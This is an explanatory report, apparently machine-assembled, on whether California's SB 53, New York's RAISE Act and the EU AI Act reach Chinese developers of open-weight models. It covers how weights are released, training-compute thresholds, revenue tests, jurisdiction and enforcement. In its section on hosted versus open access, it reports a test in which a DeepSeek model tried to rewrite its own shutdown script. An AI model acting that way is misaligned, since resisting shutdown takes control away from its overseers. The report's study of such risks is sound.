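# Can California, New York and EU AI laws bind foreign developers of open-weight models?

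## What does it mean for a law to reach a developer abroad?

California, New York and the European Union each have a law that places duties on developers of the most capable AI models. California's is SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's is the RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act). The EU's is the AI Act, a much broader statute with a chapter on general-purpose models. Broadly, the laws require developers to explain how they handle their models' risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

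Some of the most capable models come from companies in China, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. These companies publish open weights, which are a model's trained numerical parameters that anyone can download and run. Someone in California or France can therefore use a Chinese model without its developer ever dealing with that person or place. When lawyers ask whether a law "reaches" such a developer, they may be asking whether the law covers the company, whether a court has authority over it, or whether anyone can make it pay or obey, and the answers to these questions often differ.

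### How an open-weight release works

A language model consists of very large files of numbers, called weights, and a small amount of code for combining them. The developer sets the weights by training, which is the expensive part, and then uploads the files to a repository, a website for storing and sharing models. The best known is Hugging Face. Moonshot AI followed a common sequence with its current flagship, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company introduced the model in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, offered it immediately through its own apps, and promised the weights by 4 November 2026. On 5 November, TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face.

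From that point the developer plays no further part. Moonshot AI's repository page, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the commands for installing vLLM, a free program for running models, and starting a server on the user's own machine. Prompts and answers stay on that machine. The practical limit is size. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far too large for any home computer, since its 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, released on 4 December 2026, is about eighty times smaller, counting its main parameters. *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen4-35B-A3B* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as small enough to run at home.

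Users can also change what they download. The Hugging Face page of Qwen, Alibaba's model team, gives instructions for fine-tuning the model (training it further on the user's own data), compressing it, and saving the result as a new repository. That copy is then in the user's account, and the original developer cannot recall it. The licence usually permits all this. Qwen4-35B-A3B is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets developers and companies anywhere download, deploy and commercially use the model for free, according to Yicai's *千问大模型正式开源Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026).

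Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro will probably do so through a host, a company that stores or serves models made by others. Sacra's *Moonshot AI*, a profile by an investment research firm, names Fireworks AI and Together AI as hosts of Kimi models. Databricks, a data-software company, offers them on its platform, and oaoage's *Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) lists Amazon's and Google's clouds among the places to run the new Qwen model. The customer pays the host, and under a permissive licence the developer need not know that the customer exists. Moonshot has begun to depart from this with the licence of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, which requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot once its group takes in more than $20 million over twelve months. According to Sacra, Reuters reported in August 2026 that Moonshot was seeking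 up to 30% of K3-related revenue from Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

Access through an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model) works differently because the model stays on computers that the developer controls. The developer can therefore filter requests, shut out a user or a country, or close the service. In DeepSeek's *DSeek Open Platform Terms of Service* (2026), the company reserves the right to suspend or end its API and gives no warranty that the API will be available in every jurisdiction. Moonshot used this kind of control in July 2026, when demand for Kimi K3 exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions three days after the launch but still planned to release the weights, which would let other organisations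 host the model themselves.

The difference also matters for safety. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a test by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters on. Anyone who runs the weights privately can leave out such filters. DeepSeek accounts for this in its December 2026 risk policy. It approves hosted services and downloadable weights separately and, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), tests models without its service's safeguards when considering them for open release.

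If a regulator orders a developer to stop serving a model that runs only on the developer's computers, compliance makes the model unavailable. Once the weights are public, the developer can fully comply with the same order, but every existing copy will still work.

### Scope, jurisdiction and enforcement

A law's statutory scope is the set of companies and conduct that its text covers. A legislature can define that scope to include firms anywhere in the world, as the EU has done for model providers.

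Personal jurisdiction is a court's authority over a particular defendant. An American court must have it before it can decide a case against a company, and it depends largely on the company's connections with the state where the court sits. A statute may cover a developer, yet a court may still dismiss the case because the developer lacks those connections. Conversely, shareholders may be able to sue Alibaba in New York over the shares it has listed there, but that would not mean the RAISE Act covers its Qwen models. In the EU, the Commission can fine a model provider without suing first, and the provider can then challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice.

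Enforcement power is the legal and practical ability to collect a fine or compel compliance. It depends on what the company has within the authority's reach (bank accounts, offices, customers who owe it money), whether courts in the company's home country will help, and how much the company wants to keep its access to the market.

Italy's dealings with DeepSeek show how a law can fully apply to a foreign company and still be hard to enforce against it. On 28 January 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where the data went. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, did not apply to it. The Garante concluded that the GDPR did apply, including the duty to appoint a representative in the EU, because DeepSeek offered its service to people in Italy, according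 to Chambers and Partners' *Information Technology 2026* (2026). But DeepSeek had no European establishment and kept its users' data on servers in China, according to *DeepSeek and the China data question* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. There was little in Italy to inspect or seize. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to block Italian access, and the app left the Italian app stores, but people could still reach it with a VPN, a tool that disguises a user's location, as the privacy-software company Usercentrics noted. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a study of how regulators responded to the company, reports that DeepSeek did not name an EU representative until late May 2025.

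The failure was partial, since losing its place in the app stores harmed DeepSeek and the representative did eventually appear. South Korea's privacy regulator did better. *DeepSeek One Year Later* credits it with securing the company's cooperation and the return of the service within ten weeks of sustained engagement. Both regulators had leverage because DeepSeek wanted to offer a service in their countries, so they would not have the same leverage over a developer that only uploads weights.

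### The three laws

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and California's Attorney General enforces it through civil actions, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It mostly requires disclosure. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model and must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. The largest developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also protects whistleblowers. Which duties apply to a developer depends on thresholds of computing power and revenue.

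The RAISE Act applies from 1 January 2027. After amendments in March 2026 it follows California's law closely, but it gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can write further rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a large developer must also file a statement giving its business names, principal address, each of its New York offices and, if it is privately held, every owner of 5% or more. Wiley's account of California's law describes no such duty.

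The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before the rules applied have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, with some relief for open-source releases. Those whose models carry systemic risk must also evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties are heavier than those either state imposes because they cover how the provider handles the risk as well as what it publishes. The Commission's guidance for providers counts a download as one way of placing a model on the EU market and includes companies established outside the EU.

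### The companies and their ties

The table shows where DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot stood in early December 2026. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026), an October newsletter survey of open model releases, includes DeepSeek's latest open model.

| | DeepSeek | Alibaba (Qwen team) | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat | Hangzhou | Hangzhou | Beijing |
| Latest open release | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October 2026) | Qwen4-35B-A3B (December 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) |
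| Licence | MIT for most releases | Apache 2.0 | Moonshot's own |
| Paid services open to US and EU customers | Prepaid API | Cloud API, including the closed flagship Qwen4-Max | Kimi subscriptions, business plans, API |
| Contracting entity | Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Co., Ltd. | Alibaba's cloud business | Beijing Moonshot Technology Co., Ltd. in mainland China; separate terms elsewhere |
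| Presence in the US or EU | No European establishment, but an EU data-protection representative; no known US office | New York stock listing; data centres in California, Virginia and Germany | None known |

The company that contracts with customers is the obvious one to sue or fine. An earlier version of DeepSeek's API terms (DeepSeek, 2025) named one company in Hangzhou and one in Beijing as joint operators. The April 2026 version names only the Hangzhou company, and the privacy policy (DeepSeek, 2026) puts the same company in control of DeepSeek's apps and website. The 2026 terms also specify mainland Chinese law and the courts at the company's registered office for disputes with customers. That clause does not bind an attorney general or the Commission, because they are not parties to the contract.

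Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) cover only users in mainland China and direct everyone else to kimi.ai, which has its own terms. So a customer in Paris may not be contracting with the Beijing company, which AI Agent Index's *Kimi OK Computer* also lists as Moonshot's legal entity. Alibaba's group uses a company outside China for at least one AI product. Under DingTalk's *WUKONG TERMS OF SERVICE* (2026), customers of its Wukong agent deal with DingTalk (Singapore) Private Limited.

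The main hosts are based much closer to the regulators than the developers are. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. Google, Databricks, Together AI and Fireworks AI are Californian companies, and Amazon and Microsoft run their clouds from Washington State. The main exception is ModelScope, Alibaba's repository in China. What the law can require of hosts is a separate question from what it can require of developers.

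This report applies each legal rule to the same three release patterns. In a weights-only release, the developer uploads weights to a public repository and sells nothing in the state or the EU. With weights plus paid service, the developer also sells customers there access to the model through an app or an API. With weights plus local presence, the developer or an affiliate also has an office, subsidiary, data centre or other assets there.

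DeepSeek and Moonshot belong under "weights plus paid service". DeepSeek's EU representative does not change that, because it is a contact for data-protection authorities, not a branch of the business. Licence fees from American cloud companies would give Moonshot another tie to the United States, and a creditor might try to intercept them, but they would not give it an office there. Alibaba belongs under "weights plus local presence", although the data centres and the stock-market listing belong to the wider group. Whether they count against the part of the group that trains and releases Qwen depends on the rule in question.

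None of the three is a weights-only developer today, but each could move closer to being one by closing its paid service to customers in California, New York and the EU while leaving its weights on Hugging Face. DeepSeek and Moonshot could do this very quickly because they have no known offices there to close.

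## Which foreign developers meet the laws' size thresholds?

All three laws set thresholds for the computation used to train a model, and the two state laws also set thresholds for the revenue of the developer's corporate group. These thresholds apply equally wherever the developer is based. On the best available estimates, the leading Chinese open models of 2026 are too small for California's and New York's laws but large enough for the EU's basic rules, and at least one probably also passes the EU's higher threshold.

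### The thresholds

SB 53 covers "frontier models", which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOPs (AGORA's archive copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, which is true of every model discussed here. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a frontier model. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The RAISE Act uses the same two figures.

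Most of SB 53's duties apply only to developers that meet both thresholds (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*). A frontier developer with less revenue must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the fines Singer and Phillips-Robins describe apply to large frontier developers, so a small laboratory with a very large model would have duties under SB 53 but would not face its main penalty.

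The AI Act has no revenue threshold, and its compute thresholds are much lower than the 10^26 FLOP used by California and New York. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. This test is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech falls outside the rules even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk, which brings the heaviest duties.

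### How much compute the Chinese models used

Developers often keep their training compute to themselves, but outsiders can estimate it from the number of parameters that work on each token (a word or piece of a word) and the number of tokens in the training data. Each parameter takes about six operations per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it. So:

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

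The Commission gives this formula for dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. The large Chinese models are mixtures of experts, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token. Kimi K3, for example, uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*. For these models, the formula should count only active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, so using the total would make the estimate about 33 times too high and wrongly place the model above 10^26.

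DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training it took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or a thirtieth of the state threshold of 10^26. Moonshot's K2 took slightly less, about 3.0 × 10^24, based on the figures in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025). These figures are historical, but even a model with 50 billion active parameters would need about 333 trillion training tokens to pass the threshold.

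DeepSeek's V4 generation is roughly three times V3's scale. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that DeepSeek used 32 trillion tokens for V4. If V4 Pro trained on all of them, its pre-training (the long first stage, which gives a model its general abilities) took about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP. This is just under the EU's upper threshold and less than a tenth of the states' threshold.

The newer V4.1 Flash is smaller, with 552 billion parameters in total (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*). If it also trained on 32 trillion tokens, it would need about 52 billion active parameters to pass 10^25, which is over 9% of its total and three times the share that V4 Pro uses. To pass 10^26, it would need 521 billion active parameters, nearly all of them.

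Kimi K3 is the largest of the open models by this measure. It has 104 billion active parameters, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, so its training compute would pass 10^25 FLOP at about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 at about 160 trillion. Its token count is unconfirmed. Training it on K2's 15.5 trillion tokens would take 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, V4's 32 trillion would take 2.0 × 10^25, and 50 trillion would take 3.1 × 10^25. K3 is probably above 10^25, because otherwise Moonshot would have trained a much larger model on no more data than K2. The current flagship, K3.1 Pro, has the same total number of parameters. If Moonshot built it by training K3 further, K3's compute counts towards K3.1 Pro's total.

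Alibaba is the hardest developer to classify. Its Qwen4-35B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters (the "A3B" in the name). If it was trained on 36 trillion tokens, a count that appears in two of the Commission's worked examples, training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. That makes it a general-purpose model in the EU, but not one presumed to pose systemic risk. There appears to be no reliable public estimate of the training compute for Alibaba's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that Alibaba's much older Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so a 2026 flagship has very likely passed 10^25. To pass 10^26 with 36 trillion tokens, it would need about 463 billion active parameters, more than four times as many as Kimi K3.

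| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | EU general-purpose (10^23) | EU systemic risk (10^25) | State laws (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.4 × 10^24, pre-training only | Above | Borderline | Below |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3–4 × 10^24, if 3–4% of parameters are active and it used 32 trillion tokens | Above | Probably below | Below |
| Kimi K3 | 1–3 × 10^25, pre-training only | Above | Probably above | Probably below |
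| Kimi K3.1 Pro | K3's total plus later training, if built from K3 | Above | Probably above | Probably below |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | About 6.5 × 10^23, at 36 trillion tokens | Probably above | Below | Below |
| Qwen4-Max (closed) | Unknown | Above | Probably above | Unknown |

The state column may soon change. If the middle estimate for K3 is right, Moonshot increased its training compute almost sevenfold between July 2025 and July 2026. Another increase of that size over the following year would take it past 10^26 in mid-2027. DeepSeek's training compute grew more slowly, about threefold in the sixteen months from V3 to V4, and at that pace would not pass 10^26 until about 2029. Both projections are rough because each rests on two models, and access to chips could change either one. Epoch AI dates the first model above 10^26 worldwide, xAI's Grok-3, to February 2025 and projected around 30 such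 models by the start of 2027.

### What counts towards the total

The estimates above mostly cover pre-training, but the laws count more than that. Under SB 53, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks and the training strengthens the approaches that worked. Moonshot did a lot of this for K3, creating 51.2 million sandboxes (isolated virtual machines for the model to work in) across training and evaluation, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training, even the highest K3 estimate above would only double to about 6 × 10^25.

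The Commission's guidelines count nearly all compute that adds to a model's capabilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic data, even if the developer later discards the data. The guidelines exclude compute used for evaluations, failed experiments and, most importantly here, training any "parent" model used in distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

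The exclusion could decide whether V4 Pro crosses the 10^25 threshold. Its estimated pre-training compute is only about 6% below that figure, so a modest amount of later training would push it over. According to Kili Technology, DeepSeek trained separate specialist models and merged their abilities into V4 through distillation. Training the specialists looks like compute that the guidelines exclude, but the compute used to generate their material for V4 would count if DeepSeek kept that material private. The Commission also accepts any estimate that the provider believes to be accurate within 30%, so DeepSeek could report 9.4 × 10^24 in good faith even if the true figure were 1.2 × 10^25.

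SB 53's definition has no such exclusion. Moonshot trained nine in-house teacher models for K3 and distilled them into one. California could argue that training the teachers was a stage in modifying a single foundation model, and Moonshot could answer that they were separate models. If the teacher belongs to another company, its training compute probably does not count under SB 53 either, because the definition refers to modifications that "the developer applies". A laboratory that relies heavily on a competitor's model for training can thus gain capability that its compute total does not reflect.

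Better methods have the same effect. Moonshot says K3's design and training are about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, so the same amount of compute now produces a more capable model. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that DeepSeek's latest models fell below SB 53's threshold, even though US government testing had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American models.

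### Revenue and the affiliate rule

SB 53 defines an affiliate as anyone who directly or indirectly controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The revenue test adds up the gross revenues of the developer and all its affiliates, including sales outside California. Alibaba therefore meets the revenue threshold regardless of what its Qwen team earns, because the group's shops, logistics and cloud business together bring in more than $100 billion a year, over two hundred times the threshold.

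That revenue would matter only if Alibaba also had a frontier model. If Qwen4-Max turned out to have been trained with more than 10^26 operations, Alibaba would be a large frontier developer, but its framework and transparency reports would have to cover only its frontier models, which would not include Qwen4-35B-A3B.

Moonshot's revenue was probably below $500 million in 2025, and it is unclear whether it will reach that level in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the company's annual recurring revenue had passed $200 million, citing its financial adviser. That figure projects current subscriptions and contracts over a full year, whereas the statutory threshold is based on revenue received in the previous calendar year. If Moonshot earned $100 million in the first half of 2026, it would need four times as much, $400 million, in the second half to reach the threshold for 2027. This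 is possible given K3's popularity and the licence fees Moonshot is seeking from American cloud companies. Fortune also names Alibaba among Moonshot's backers, but Alibaba's revenue counts only if it controls Moonshot, because an investor without control is not an affiliate.

DeepSeek's revenue is harder to judge, and its affiliates' revenue may matter more than its API sales. The company grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund co-founded by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded DeepSeek. If Liang controls both, High-Flyer's fee income counts towards DeepSeek's total, and a large fund can earn very high fees in a good year.

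The size thresholds don't depend on how a company releases its models. A developer that only uploads weights, and earns nothing from them in California or New York, can still be a large frontier developer because of its group's sales in China. A developer that closed its paid service to American customers would fall below the threshold only if its group's remaining revenue was too low to meet it.

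### How a regulator could verify compute

Anyone can count the parameters in an open-weight model's published files and see from its configuration how many work on each token, so the developer cannot hide that part of the training-compute formula. The published files don't show how many tokens the model was trained on. A regulator has to get that number from the developer's technical report, from the developer itself, or from indirect evidence.

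Compute can be estimated indirectly from benchmark scores. Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew and found an average error of a factor of 2.2. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times the true figure. The error for Qwen-2.5 72B was slightly smaller than average, but the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which would have wrongly put the model over the EU's upper threshold. Such estimates can show that a model is far from a threshold, but they are weak evidence against a company whose model is close to one.

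Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed actually achieved. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second and achieves 40% of it, a company with 10,000 chips would need about 58 days to reach the middle estimate for K3, 2 × 10^25 operations, and more than nine months to reach 10^26. Training on that scale leaves invoices, electricity bills and data-centre logs. Some of these records may be outside China, since Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad, according to Dylan Patel of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, as reported by The Decoder.

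Company accounts can help too. Epoch AI has used financial disclosures by two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, to study what they spend on computing. Private companies disclose less, and the accounts of a group like Alibaba would have to separate model training from the rest of its cloud business to be useful.

The Commission has stronger legal tools than California's Attorney General. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate the model and impose fines. A provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks if its model meets the 10^25 threshold, and before training ends if it can already tell that the model will probably meet it. The Attorney General would normally have to prove in a civil action that the company had trained a model above 10^26. The legislature seems to have foreseen this difficulty, since SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to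 recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### Designation without the compute threshold

Even when these numbers are missing, the Commission can designate a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk under Article 51(1)(b) of the EU AI Act if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Under Annex XIII, it must consider the model's parameters, data, compute, input and output types, benchmark results, and reach in the EU market. A model is presumed to have a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

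The Commission can download an open model's weights and test them without the developer's help. Reach is harder to show for a weights-only release, because people who download the files or use a host need not register with the developer. The Commission would therefore have to rely mostly on evidence of capability, some of which already exists. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026) tested how well six models could improve other AI systems by changing those systems' training data, training methods and surrounding software. The systems that Kimi K3 produced scored highest, at 38.3%, slightly ahead of those from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

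A single benchmark does not settle a model's classification, and providers can contest it. Moonshot acknowledged in its K3 announcement that the model trails the strongest closed models overall, which would help if the company tried to rebut the presumption that applies above 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot would bear the burden of proof, and the Commission does not accept safety measures as a reason to avoid the classification. A provider whose model the Commission designates based on capability can request a reassessment after six months. If a provider fails to notify the Commission that its model passed 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can still designate the model and fine the provider for the omission.

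In spring 2025, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute" and pointed out that the AI Office could designate models by capability, as reported in Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. The law firm thought the Commission was highly likely to consider DeepSeek for designation. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced the designation of any Chinese model.

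The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, and the pressure is mostly to raise it. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, despite calls from experts and EU governments. If the Commission raised it to the states' 10^26, Kimi K3 would probably no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and the Commission would have to designate it by capability to keep it under the heavier rules.

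## What ties a developer to California or New York under the two statutes?

A Chinese company could train a model above 10^26 FLOP, earn billions of dollars at home and never deal with anyone in California or New York. New York's law has a clause limiting it to models with some link to the state. California's law has no such clause, so a court would have to decide what link it requires. No Chinese open model appears to have passed 10^26 FLOP yet, but one of Moonshot's could in 2027.

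### Duties and penalties

Both laws address "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers models that give expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of their developer or user. The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies this definition and most of the duties from SB 53.

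| Duty | Who owes it | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Same |
| Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model | All frontier developers; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | Before or at deployment | Same |
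| Send the state summaries of risk assessments about internal use | Large frontier developers | Normally every three months | Same |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Yes | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs | Large frontier developers | No | Yes |
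| Protect employees who report dangers | All frontier developers | Yes | No |

Neither law forbids developers from publishing weights. A developer must explain in its framework how it secures its "unreleased" weights, which implies that it may release others.

The transparency report is the most important duty for an open release because it is due when the developer deploys the model. Under both laws, deploying a model means making it available for others to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Uploading weights to a public repository clearly fits this definition, even if the download is free. The definition excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, but a developer would find it hard to claim this exclusion for a "research preview" if the licence allowed commercial use.

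A smaller frontier developer could meet this duty with little work. The report must list the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A model card (the descriptive page that usually accompanies a release) counts if it contains all of this, and developers of open models already publish much of it there.

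The duty to report incidents suits open-weight models less well. California's 15-day deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, and New York's 72-hour deadline runs from when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. A developer cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so it may never learn of an incident. Reportable incidents include unauthorised access to or modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury, but this category will rarely apply to a model whose licence lets anyone download and modify it.

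Only large frontier developers face the main fines, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and, in New York, up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. The attorneys general can seek them when a company fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited misleading statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. Neither law specifies how to count violations. If each missing document is a separate violation, a large developer that released one model without a framework or a transparency report would face up to $2 million in California. In New York, where it would also be missing a required disclosure statement, it would face up to $7 million, or 1.4% of annual revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million revenue threshold.

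The attorneys general may have other remedies. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists injunctions among the remedies in New York, but the penalty section of S. 8828 provides only for fines. Both laws preserve remedies under existing law, however. California's Unfair Competition Law lets the Attorney General seek injunctions against unlawful business practices and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law allows injunctions against businesses that repeatedly break the law. These remedies could matter for smaller frontier developers, which are exempt from the main fines.

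### How a court might limit SB 53

Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer if it trains a frontier model. The full text in AGORA's archive does not require the company to be based in California, train there or sell anything there. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, concludes that the law "may have extraterritorial application". Gluck makes a similar point and adds that Governor Gavin Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint beyond the state's borders. That is weak evidence that the law applies abroad, because Newsom could hope other governments would copy it without believing that it applied in China.

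Taken literally, the definition would cover a laboratory in Hangzhou that trained a very large model and never released it. The laboratory would have to send regular risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. Its safety engineers could sue in California if it punished them for reporting a danger, since the whistleblower chapter uses the same definition. A court is very unlikely to accept such odd results, so it would have to read some limit into the definition.

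California courts presume that the Legislature does not intend its laws to govern events outside the state, unless a law clearly expresses the opposite intention or a court can reasonably infer it from the law's language, purpose, subject matter or history. In the leading modern case, *Sullivan v. Oracle* (2011), three instructors who lived in Colorado and Arizona trained customers to use Oracle's software, mostly in their home states but sometimes in California. The California Supreme Court held that the state's overtime law covered the full days and weeks they worked in California. It also held that the Unfair Competition Law did not cover their unpaid overtime in other states, even though Oracle had decided at its California headquarters to treat them as exempt from overtime. The unlawful act was the failure to pay overtime, not the decision to classify them as exempt, and the court did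 not treat that failure as a California event merely because the policy came from there.

Under the same reasoning, a court would ask where a violation of SB 53 happens. Releasing weights is lawful only if the developer also publishes a transparency report. The developer would argue that any omission took place in Hangzhou, where its staff run the website and uploaded the files. The Attorney General would argue that it took place in California, because people there were offered the model without the required report.

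An older case, *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), helps the Attorney General. A brokerage's Atlanta office had recorded telephone calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law allowed this, but the California Supreme Court applied California's stricter privacy law because the clients were in California. The comparison is imperfect, since the brokers were talking to particular Californians, whereas a developer that uploads weights may not know who downloads them.

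SB 53's text supports arguments both for and against applying it to conduct outside California. The Legislature's findings refer to alerting policymakers and the public to risks from "the very most advanced" AI systems, which include systems built elsewhere, and section 5 requires courts to interpret the law liberally. But the findings also emphasize California's own companies and benefits for Californians. Section 5 does not mention foreign conduct, and on its own it probably does not overcome the presumption against extraterritorial application.

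Two other California AI laws are more specific about place than SB 53. The AI Transparency Act, which requires tools for detecting AI-generated content, covers large systems that are publicly accessible within the state. AB 2013, a 2024 law on training data, applies to systems made publicly available to Californians, whether or not they pay. The Attorney General could argue that the Legislature left such wording out of SB 53 because it wanted a broader law. The developer could answer that the Legislature knows how to cover products offered from abroad and did not do so in SB 53. A likely compromise is for a court to require roughly the same connection as AB 2013, that Californians can get the model.

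The court need not choose one connection for the whole law. In *Oman v. Delta Air Lines* (2020), a case about flight attendants who spent only part of their time in California, the state's Supreme Court explained that the links sufficient for one statute may not suffice for another. Applied to SB 53, this approach would treat its duties differently:

- The transparency report would be due when the developer makes a model available to people in California.
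- Summaries about internal use would be due only if the developer uses the model in California, for example in an office or data centre there.
- The duty to report an incident would be strongest when the incident harmed people or property in California.
- Whistleblower protection would belong to employees who work in California.

The duty to publish a framework is harder to tie to California because it does not depend on deployment. A court could still limit that duty to the models that the developer offers to Californians. Then a developer that only uploads weights would have to publish a framework and a transparency report, but would not have to report to California on how it uses its models in Beijing.

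### Do free downloads count as "doing business"?

SB 53 does not contain the phrase "doing business," although people often assume that a state law covers companies doing business in the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said while defending SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, that it would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever the company was based. A court would give little weight to one legislator's remark about a different bill, but it might still use "doing business" as a familiar way to limit SB 53. The result would then depend heavily on which definition of the phrase it chose.

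The California Consumer Privacy Act applies to for-profit companies that do business in the state, collect residents' personal information and exceed one of several size thresholds. It does not define "doing business", but it exempts commercial conduct wholly outside California. A developer that sells chatbot subscriptions to Californians would struggle to claim that exemption. A developer that only uploads weights to Hugging Face probably collects no personal information from downloaders, so the Act would not apply to it, however "doing business" is defined.

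California tax law defines doing business more precisely. Under section 23101 of the Revenue and Taxation Code, a company does business in California if it actively engages in a "transaction for the purpose of financial or pecuniary gain or profit", or if its California sales exceed an inflation-adjusted amount, now above $700,000, or a quarter of its total sales, whichever is lower. Property and payroll have separate, much lower thresholds. Somewhat more than 3,000 Californians paying $20 a month for a chatbot would put a company over the sales threshold. Free downloads add nothing to sales, and the developer does not own the Hugging Face servers that store the files.

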